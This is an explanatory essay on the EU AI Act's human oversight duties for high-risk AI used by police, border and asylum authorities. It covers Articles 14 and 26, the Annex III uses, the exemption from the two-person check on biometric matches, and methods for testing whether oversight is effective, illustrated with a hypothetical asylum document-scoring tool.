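# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and the exemptions for police and migration authorities

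## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the authorities they cover

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules are stricter for AI systems whose use could do more harm. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows only under requirements that include human oversight. People who understand the system must supervise it while it runs and be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it.

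Police forces and the authorities that handle borders, migration and asylum use many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their exemption from its human oversight rules covers only one requirement, which concerns remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Normally two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but these authorities may skip that extra check under certain conditions. The rest of Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight, applies to their systems as it does to a hospital's.

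### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, divides AI into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, two of which matter a good deal to police. One ban covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's traits or behaviour from personal data). The other covers real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with some exceptions. Most AI falls into the lowest level, minimal risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places systems that have only transparency duties one level higher, such as chatbots, which must disclose that the user is dealing with a machine.

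The AI Act places high-risk systems between banned practices and chatbots in its ranking of risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as lifts and medical devices. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes those by police and migration authorities.

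Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *High risk AI systems*. Second, it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives the example of software that transcribes and translates interviews for the case file. If the software also assessed the speaker's credibility, it would be high-risk. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk.

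The provider makes this judgment before any authority looks at it. It must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission later proposed to abolish that registration, but negotiators dropped the proposal in the talks that led to the 2026 amendments. The judgment matters because the oversight duties do not apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

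### Providers and deployers

The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The definitions in Article 3, reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, allow a public authority to be either.

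When a company sells facial recognition software to a police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the software so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign competent people to oversee the software and must monitor how it runs.

Some authorities build their own tools, and they can count as providers without selling them, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. A police force whose analysts write a tool and start using it under the force's name is therefore both provider and deployer, with the duties of both. The same is true of a migration office that hires a contractor to build a tool and then runs it under the office's name. In either case the authority has the legal duty to build in the means of oversight,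 even if a contractor did the programming, and is also responsible for the people who oversee the system.

### The police and migration uses in Annex III

Three of the eight points in Annex III concern these authorities: point 1 on biometrics (which also covers private users), point 6 on law enforcement, and point 7 on migration, asylum and border control. The table shortens the wording of the online copy of *Annex III* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The examples come from the European Commission's migration page and its companion pages, *Biometrics* and *Law Enforcement*.

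| Entry | Listed use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Remote biometric identification | Comparing faces filmed in a stadium with a database after an incident |
| 1(b) | Sorting people by sensitive or protected attributes inferred from biometric data | Inferring passengers' ethnic origin from airport cameras |
| 1(c) | Emotion recognition | A police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" |
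| 6(a) | Assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime | Scoring the danger to someone who faces domestic violence |
| 6(b) | Polygraphs and similar tools | Reading a suspect's facial micro-expressions during an interrogation |
| 6(c) | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Detecting forged signatures |
| 6(d) | Assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, not solely by profiling, or assessing personality or past criminal behaviour | Scoring a detained young suspect's likelihood of reoffending |
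| 6(e) | Profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime | Flagging online users for possible extremist ties |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools | Analysing an applicant's voice during a visa interview |
| 7(b) | Assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person poses on or after entry | Ranking visa applicants by the predicted chance that they will overstay |
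| 7(c) | Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints | Checking an applicant's phone data against the stated route |
| 7(d) | Detecting, recognising or identifying people in border or migration management | A surveillance tower that spots people near a land border and triggers a patrol |

Facial recognition is the clearest case. Suppose a camera on private property films a burglar, and police run the image against a database to identify him. The Commission places this use in point 1(a) of the high-risk list. That point covers cameras on private land because, unlike the ban on real-time identification, it is not limited to publicly accessible spaces.

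The Commission's examples of evidence software under point 6(c) include software that checks whether someone has manipulated CCTV footage or a phone recording. They also include software that helps police assess an informant's reliability by checking the informant's statements for consistency, comparing them with verified facts and looking at how accurate the informant was in earlier cases. Software that only sharpens a blurred image falls outside point 6(c), because only a human expert then judges the reliability of the evidence.

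In an asylum case, an authority might record an applicant's speech and use software to indicate the likely country or region of origin, which the caseworker then considers in deciding whether to believe the applicant's account. This use falls under point 7(c) rather than point 1(a), because the software does not identify the applicant. The requirement that two people confirm a system's output applies only to systems under point 1(a), so the exemption from it changes nothing for a speech analysis tool of this kind.

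Having a human make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In the Commission's example of the detained young suspect, the system is high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and make the final decision themselves. Listing a use also does not authorise it. Points 1, 6 and 7 cover the listed uses only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, so the entries on polygraphs do not make polygraphs lawful anywhere.

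### What the list leaves out

The main exclusion in point 1(a) is identity verification, which means comparing a person's biometric data with data they provided earlier, solely to confirm that they are who they claim to be. For example, a tool is not high-risk if an officer at a roadside check uses it to compare a driver's live fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's ID card. Point 1(a) also excludes identification that is not remote. The Commission's example is a stadium entrance where visitors step in front of a camera that checks them against a list of banned people. Lawmakers singled out remote identification because, according to *Recital 54* in the Act's explanatory preamble, technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results and discrimination, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disabilities.

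Point 7(d) excludes the verification of travel documents, but the Commission puts software that detects forged or altered documents under point 7(c) when it is used as a step in deciding whether someone qualifies for a visa or for protection. The same program can therefore be on the list when a visa office uses it but not when a border post does.

Much police technology is not high-risk because it does not assess or identify a particular person. The Commission gives the examples of software that forecasts where burglaries are likely, automated number plate readers, gunshot detectors, and video tools that follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline. For systems used at sea, the classification depends on the intended purpose. A system that detects people so that a patrol can intercept them is high-risk, but one with the same sensing ability is not if an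 authority uses it only to coordinate rescues. The Act's oversight duties do not apply to any of these excluded tools, whoever uses them.

The Commission's readings are provisional. They match its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

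### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments both had to agree on it.

- **April 2021.** The Commission published its proposal.
- **6 December 2022.** The governments adopted their negotiating position in the Council, known as the general approach.
- **June 2023.** Parliament adopted its own position, which included a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance.
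- **December 2023.** Negotiators reached a political deal after three days of talks and, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts, departed from Parliament's full ban. The talks were a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions.
- **2024.** Parliament passed the Act in March and the Council gave final approval in May. Publication followed on 12 July.
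- **2026.** The institutions amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators agreed on it at 4:30 in the morning on 7 May, according to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the press release European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

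Older commentary on the Act can mislead readers because some article numbers changed before it became law. The deployer's duties were in Article 29 of the drafts and are now in Article 26. The drafts of 2021 and 2022 also said "user" where the law says "deployer". Criticism of "Article 29" from those years is therefore about the present Article 26, while the present Article 29 deals with the bodies that certify AI systems. Article 14 kept its number.

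### When the duties apply

Police and migration authorities do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. Those rules, which include Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2030 for systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market or in service.

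The new dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. They are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards appear. They were still in place on 20 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to count on another extension. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and marks amended passages, shows no change to the oversight provision.

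Parts of the Act already bind police. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, as has a duty concerning staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened that duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because member states were late in setting up the national authorities to supervise them and the technical standards were not ready, according to the preamble to the Omnibus. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Without such standards, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "effectively overseen" requires of a design. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended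 one in August 2025, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard came out only in October 2026 and deals with quality management, so providers still had no harmonised standard on human oversight.

Politics also shaped the Omnibus, which Caroli describes as a response to industry's demands and part of a wider EU drive to simplify rules for the sake of competitiveness. In Caroli's account, the hardest dispute was over AI in industrial products, and police use plays no part.

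The lack of technical standards is a better reason to delay the rules for providers than for deployers. A police force can choose and train the officers who will supervise a system without a technical standard, but it needs the provider's instructions for use, because Article 26 bases the deployer's duties on them. A provider that is unsure what the law requires of its design will struggle to write good instructions, so an earlier date for deployers alone would probably have achieved little.

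## What Articles 14 and 26 require of makers and users

Suppose a company sells an asylum office a tool for assessing documents. A caseworker uploads the papers in an applicant's file, and the tool gives each one a credibility score between 0 and 100. One applicant's birth certificate scores 22. The company is the provider, which has the design duty under Article 14, and the office is the deployer, which has the duties under Article 26. The caseworker is assigned to oversee the tool.

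The caseworker's role could be nominal or effective. In the nominal version, the tool shows a red "22" without giving reasons, and the caseworker clicks "confirm" because the next screen will not open otherwise. The software then adds a sentence about doubtful documents to the draft decision. In the effective version, the caseworker can see that the tool lowered the certificate's score because of its stamp, and that it was trained on only nine certificates from that province. The caseworker looks up the stamp, learns that the registry changed its design a few years ago, and disregards the score. A human makes the decision in both versions, and it is not entirely clear how far the law requires the effective one.

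### Why the caseworker's presence does not change the classification

The tool is high-risk in both versions. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 list software that gives credibility signals on asylum documents under point 7(c) of Annex III, because mistakes there can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. The tool remains high-risk even though a human makes the final decision, as does the score for the detained young suspect. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

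The caseworker's role may help to show that a tool does only a narrow or preparatory task and so qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). The document tool would not qualify, because the Commission treats an output as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as a reference to the relevant legal provisions. In its view, a specific evaluation of the case plays a decisive role. Software that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's earlier and current statements can be exempt, but not if it also labels those differences as credibility concerns. A provider cannot avoid the rules by adding a credibility score to an assistant whose other functions are harmless, because the Commission assesses the combination as a whole.

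The section on human involvement in the European Commission's guidelines rules out exempting a system from the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and it attaches no condition about that person's powers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a compliance consultant's paper on liability for failed oversight, does add a condition. It reports that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. A reader might wrongly conclude that adding a person who can overturn it does take the system out.

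The guidelines are a draft and cover only classification. The European Commission has announced other guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 is the place to start in interpreting them.

### What the provider must build

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the duty covers the screen a caseworker uses.

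Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A provider can meet this duty even if the office that buys the tool never questions a score, because whether anyone actually oversees the system depends on the deployer. A conscientious caseworker also does not make up for a design that hides the reasons for its scores.

Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. With the document tool, a foreseeable misuse would be an office rejecting whole claims because a single paper scored below 30.

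The paragraph adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as good data and adequate accuracy. The caseworker is therefore a backstop, and the company should first have tried to collect more than nine certificates. It cannot excuse a badly trained tool by pointing to the human who checks it.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the company could program the tool to withhold a score when it has too few samples of a document type, or write in the instructions that a document specialist should look at every score below 40. The choice matters a great deal because a built-in measure works in every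 office that buys the tool, without relying on staff to follow a written instruction.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give the people who oversee the system. The table applies them to the document tool. Its two right-hand columns are illustrations with no official status.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Nominal version | Effective version |
|---|---|---|---|
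| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The manual gives one overall accuracy figure | The screen shows accuracy by country and document type, with a warning where samples are few |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much | A standard warning appears under every score | The caseworker records a view of the document before the score appears |
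| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A red "22" | The 22, the feature that lowered it, and a note that it is not the probability of a forgery |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override needs a manager's approval | An override takes effect at once and also undoes whatever the score set in motion |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switching the tool off blocks every open file | Files move on without scores when the tool is off |

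Point (d) lets the overseer depart from the output "in any particular situation", so a tool that allowed overrides only for certain countries, or only a few times a month, would be hard to defend. The power to "reverse" the output also includes undoing its effects, so if the low score has already sent the file into a faster procedure, the caseworker needs a way to bring it back.

Point (b) only requires the provider to help the overseer *remain aware* of automation bias, and a caseworker can be aware of the bias and still follow the score.

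*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements and sorts them by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or require a document. Only 27 of the 87 directly address such a risk, but 8 of the 12 in Article 14 do. Point (a), for example, addresses the risk that overseers do not understand the system or have no suitable way to monitor it. The other four requirements in Article 14 concern processes, and none primarily concerns documents.

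The exact counts may be imprecise, since all four raters were AI specialists at the same institution and they agreed least about which requirements address an AI risk. The pattern still matters for compliance because most of Article 14 is about what people can do with a system, and documentation is poor evidence of that.

### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the grammar allows two readings. The lenient reading lets a provider leave out an ability that makes little sense for its system. For example, a stop function matters a great deal on a surveillance drone, but ignoring the output may work nearly as well on a tool that only displays a number. The strict reading requires all five abilities and allows only their form and degree to vary.

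It is also unclear what a provider may weigh against the applicant's interests, because Article 14 does not list acceptable considerations. The provider could argue that showing reasons for a score is too expensive or would teach forgers which features to fix. The provider decides first, when it designs the tool, and the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, may later disagree.

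The best guide is the test in Article 14(3), which refers to risk, autonomy and context. In an asylum case, the risk and the context both point towards demanding oversight. The European Commission describes the people concerned as often particularly vulnerable. The tool has little autonomy, since it decides nothing alone, but the Commission notes in its comments on lie detectors at borders that overreliance can give the output significant influence even where a human makes the final decision. A company that sold a credibility score without any reasons would therefore struggle to defend the omission as proportionate.

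The Commission's 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but the adopted Act requires them only to "properly understand" the "relevant" ones. The change was probably realistic, because few caseworkers could fully understand a modern machine-learning model, and even its developers may not. In the birth certificate example, the relevant limitation is the shortage of samples, which a caseworker can understand without knowing how the model computes its score.

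### What the deployer must do

The digital rights organisation Access Now sums up the deployer's obligations as correct use, human oversight and monitoring, plus a duty in certain cases to be transparent towards the people affected. For correct use, Article 26(1) requires the asylum office to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the tool in line with the provider's instructions. If the instructions exclude handwritten documents, the office has to keep caseworkers from scoring them. Blocking the upload would be the surest way, though a clear internal rule backed by some checks might also be enough.

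Under Article 26(2), the office must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. In the asylum office, these words would plausibly mean the following:

- **Competence.** The caseworker can examine a civil document without the tool.
- **Training.** The caseworker knows where this particular tool tends to go wrong.
- **Authority.** The caseworker can set a score aside without first having to persuade a manager who is worried about the backlog.
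- **Support.** The caseworker has enough time for each file and can call on a document expert.

The Act defines none of the four words, and it sets no maximum caseload, minimum hours of training or required qualification. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An office that gives each caseworker fifteen files a day and one that gives each caseworker three could therefore both claim to comply. The busier office's claim would be much weaker, since support that leaves no time to look at a document is hardly "necessary support", but an inspector would have to argue this from the Act's general wording.

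Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. This is separate from handling individual cases. The caseworker who sets aside the score of 22 has dealt with one bad score, but monitoring would mean noticing that certificates from that province score badly month after month. A single caseworker may not see enough of them to notice, so somebody in the office has to collect the overrides and look for patterns.

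Under the same paragraph, the office, as deployer, must suspend use of the tool if it has reason to think the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Police forces need not include sensitive operational data in these reports.

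The duty to suspend depends on the deployer having a *reason* to suspect a problem, which it finds by checking the tool's scores. An office that checks them properly will find more errors and so will face the duty more often. If the caseworker's role is only nominal, the office's records would show hundreds of confirmations and no overrides, which might be mistaken for evidence that the tool works well. A regulator who took a low number of reported problems as a good sign would therefore reward offices that check less.

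### Where a duty can fall between the two

Article 14(3) lets the provider leave oversight measures to the deployer, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. This works well if the instructions are specific. But suppose the company builds in no safeguards and writes in its manual that "caseworkers should critically assess each score". The office trains its caseworkers and tells them to follow the manual. Both parties can document that they did their part, but neither has made sure that caseworkers have the time or the information to assess the scores. The company does not control the caseload, and the office can reply that the manual gave no figure for it.

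Monitoring has the same weakness. The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so if these do not explain which errors to look for, the deployer has little to measure. The provider and deployer also split responsibility for automation bias. The provider must supply the system in a way that keeps the overseer aware of the problem, and the deployer must train the overseer. A printed warning from the provider and a general course from the deployer could satisfy a cursory inspection even if nobody checked whether caseworkers follow wrong scores.

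Article 14(3) partly answers this by requiring that measures the provider leaves to the deployer be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". A sensible reading is that a provider does not meet its own duty by writing an instruction that an ordinary asylum office could not realistically follow. On this reading, the provider would have to find out how asylum offices work before deciding what to leave to them. No court has yet ruled on the point, and the rules do not apply until December 2027.

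The provider may also lack information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical system that screens job applicants using another company's general-purpose AI model. The firm that builds the system is responsible for its compliance with the high-risk rules, but may be unable to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. The deployer may then struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. An asylum tool built on another company's language model would have the same problem. For example, if the tool's provider does not know why the model treats a certain kind of stamp as suspect, the caseworker will not know either.

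An office can also take on the provider's duties by accident. The European Commission points out that under Article 25 this can happen when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the office buys the software that only highlights differences between statements, then tells caseworkers to treat every highlight as a mark against the applicant, it has arguably turned an exempt tool into a credibility tool. It would then owe the design duties of Article 14 for software that it did not write and may be unable to change.

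### What makes oversight meaningful

The Act requires that people be *able* to oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose four conditions that the overseer has to meet:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from its output. The caseworker who must click "confirm" to reach the next screen has almost none.
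- **Access to knowledge.** The overseer can find out what matters about the situation. Here that includes the document itself, the reason for the low score and the shortage of samples.
- **Self-control.** The overseer is in command of their own conduct. An exhausted caseworker at the end of a long day may know what a proper check involves and still not manage it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer actually wants to do the job of reducing risk. A caseworker who sets aside high scores but never low ones has power and knowledge, and uses them for something else.

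Sterz and colleagues connect these conditions to moral responsibility. They hold that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. This explains why the confirm button seems unfair to the caseworker as well as to the applicant. It puts the caseworker's name on a decision that the caseworker had little real control over.

Of these conditions, Article 14(4) covers power and knowledge well, which a provider can design for. It covers little of self-control beyond awareness of automation bias, and it doesn't address intentions. No law could order a caseworker to care about the right things, but the deployer has a good deal of influence over intentions because it sets the targets. An office that praises staff for closing files quickly makes nominal oversight more likely, however good the screen is. The reference to "support" in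 Article 26(2) is probably the only wording in the two articles that addresses this problem.

Software that compares completed decisions with past ones can fall outside the high-risk class, but it must not replace or influence those decisions without a "proper human review". The European Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the material behind the original human assessment as well as the software's result, and the software must give information about any discrepancy it flags. The red "22" would not meet this standard. Courts are not obliged to apply this reading to Article 14, but it would be odd to expect less from the review of a high-risk tool than from the review of an exempt one.

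### A required step or a supervisor

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase "human in the loop", often given as a reason to call a system safe, mixes up two positions. They reserve it for a person without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. A human "on the loop" supervises a process that produces decisions by default, and can step in to prevent, change or override them. A person is in the loop if the process waits when they do nothing, and on the loop if it carries on.

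A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop but does not make them an overseer. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene when necessary, and who is in a position to do so in order to reduce risks substantially. A caseworker who routinely clicks "confirm" does not meet this definition, even though no decision can go out without the click. A supervisor who watches many automated decisions and can stop a bad one might protect applicants better.

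The caseworker's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. No asylum decision exists until the caseworker makes it, so the caseworker is a required step in the decision process. But the tool produces its scores without the caseworker, who can only set them aside afterwards and is therefore a supervisor of the scoring. Baum and Laux warn that combining both jobs in one person reduces critical distance, because someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to doubt it.

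They suggest two remedies. The office can add layers of oversight, such as a separate unit that reviews patterns across many files. It can also use software that shows where the caseworker's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

The timing of a check also affects whom it can help. A check before the decision takes effect can still help the person who brought in the birth certificate, while a monthly audit can help only later applicants. The office could also set limits in advance, for instance by turning off scores for any province with fewer than fifty sample documents. Baum and Laux count all of these as forms of corrective control, but only an intervention before an output takes effect can change that output.

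The caseworker's judgment also has to stay partly independent of the tool. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have changed the clinician's sense of danger. A caseworker who has used the tool's categories to assess documents for years might be in the same position, and could override a score while still relying on those categories. This is a good reason to have staff assess some documents with the scores hidden, which would also show the office whether they can still assess documents without the tool.

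The distinction does not fully match the Act. Article 14(4)(b) refers to systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so lawmakers evidently expected some decision-makers to oversee their own tools. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, and they do not claim to interpret the Act's terms. In an asylum office, a caseworker's signature on a decision proves that the caseworker was a required step in it, but does not show whether anyone oversaw the score.

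### How to test for compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained and made aware of automation bias, and whether a stop button exists. It is cheap and quick, but the nominal version of the asylum tool could pass, since it has a trained caseworker, a printed warning and an off switch. An auditor could add more items, for example on working hours or specific skills, but the list has no natural end.

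Bauer similarly complains that regulators can see that an office assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily tell whether that person could really overrule the machine. Bauer adds that this ability weakens when the system works well. A caseworker who has found two hundred scores in a row to be correct has had little practice at catching a wrong one.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. For the asylum tool, testers could slip twenty documents of known origin into the normal workload, including five that the tool scores wrongly. They would count how many of the five wrong scores the caseworkers reject and how many of the fifteen correct ones they accept. They would need both counts because a caseworker who rejected every score would catch every error but make the tool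 useless. The office's ordinary override rate could not replace this test, because a rate of one per cent might mean either that the tool is very accurate or that caseworkers are not checking its scores.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments also have problems. They require people who know how to run studies with human participants, their results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some questions also lack a correct answer to test against. Testers can forge a birth certificate and know that it is false, but they have no such certainty about whether an applicant's account of persecution is plausible. Testers would therefore learn more about how caseworkers handle document scores than about how they handle a score for the applicant's whole story.

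Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems to be too little testing for a credibility tool in asylum cases. The nominal version clearly passes every item on a simple checklist, so an office that waited for an unclear result would never run the experiment. It would be safer to test before the tool goes into service, with the company testing the design and the office testing its own staff under a normal caseload.

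Research on this question comes from a fairly small group. Kevin Baum, an AI researcher in Saarbrücken, co-wrote the paper on compliance testing, the four conditions and the taxonomy, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper on testing is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its warning about vagueness is still convincing, because without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could claim afterwards that whatever it had done was the best possible option.

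### The unfinished European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, that could make the duty more concrete. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its page gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The standard was earlier numbered prEN 18229-1, but that number now belongs to a draft on logging, which the bodies put out for comment in May 2026 as part 1 of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

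Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) addresses several of the problems above. It has separate clauses on how to disregard, override and reverse an output, on overload, and on the time available to react. One clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Another, in the part on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, is titled "Limitations on residual risk". If the title is accurate, this clause would limit how much risk a company could pass on to an asylum office through its manual.

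The draft also divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review will need careful limits in asylum cases because, like monthly audits, it may come too late for the person concerned.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up their AI standards. It lets a draft skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and the bodies deal with comments from the enquiry in the *next* version. If the oversight draft takes this route, providers will get a standard sooner, but objections that experts raised in the autumn of 2026 will not affect its first edition. A separate international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was under enquiry until February 2026. Following it would not in itself give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised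 European standard.

According to DIN, the European draft is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It should help the company decide what the caseworker sees next to the 22, but the asylum office will probably still have to work out how many files a caseworker can properly review in a day.

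## The two-person check and what authorities are excused from

Article 14(5) of the AI Act normally requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification. This check does not apply to the asylum office's document tool, so one caseworker can lawfully oversee it. Article 14(5) lifts the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 contains no other exemption for these authorities.

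### Which systems and which steps the check covers

The two-person check applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which are listed in point 1(a) of Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the check is required because an incorrect match can have "significant consequences" for the person. A single officer may review a score that predicts reoffending, although such a score may harm a person as much as a false match.

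In the burglary example, police run an image from a private camera against a database. Suppose the system returns the name of a man with an old conviction for theft. Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, bars the force from taking any "action or decision" on the basis of that identification until two people have confirmed it. Because the rule covers actions, the force could not send a patrol to the man's flat while still verifying the match. But if a neighbour independently names the same man, police can act on that statement because they are not relying on the system.

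Article 14(5) limits what the deployer may do, but it imposes that limit through the provider's design duty. The measures that the provider builds in, or leaves to the deployer, must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. This is stricter than Article 14(4), which only requires the provider to *enable* people to oversee the system, and only as appropriate and proportionate. A provider could write software that withholds the matched person's name until two officers have each confirmed the match from their own account. It could also put the procedure in the instructions for use, though written instructions do little to ensure that staff in a busy control room follow it.

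### What "separately verified" means

The Act does not define "separately". At a minimum, two people must each compare the images, so a sergeant who countersigns a colleague's report without looking at the images has not verified the match. A stricter reading would also prevent each reviewer from knowing what the other concluded. The recital's phrase "the separate verifications by the different persons" fits both readings, and a regulator would struggle to derive the stricter one from the wording alone. Still, the stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match has less reason to check carefully.

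Under Recital 73, the reviewers may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. The officer who ran the burglary search could therefore be one reviewer, and a specialist at a forensic laboratory could be the other. With live cameras, the reviewers could be an operator in the control room and an officer on the street, as long as the officer compares the faces before stopping anyone.

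Both reviewers need "the necessary competence, training and authority", which Article 26(2) also requires of overseers in general. Authority matters here because a junior officer who cannot contradict the detective in charge of the case can at best sign off on the detective's conclusion.

Article 14(5) has no rule for disagreement. It requires confirmation by *at least* two people, so if the second officer thinks the faces differ, a police force could ask a third and still get two confirmations. The provider's instructions or the force's own procedure could and should rule this out.

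The recital adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles, so this one does not let a police force use only one reviewer. But it would help a force resist a demand for, say, a written report from each reviewer.

### What the logs record

According to Recital 73, it can be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. Article 12(3) lists what a remote identification system must be able to log. The same list was already in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), a draft of September 2022:

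- when each use of the system began and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- who took part in verifying the result

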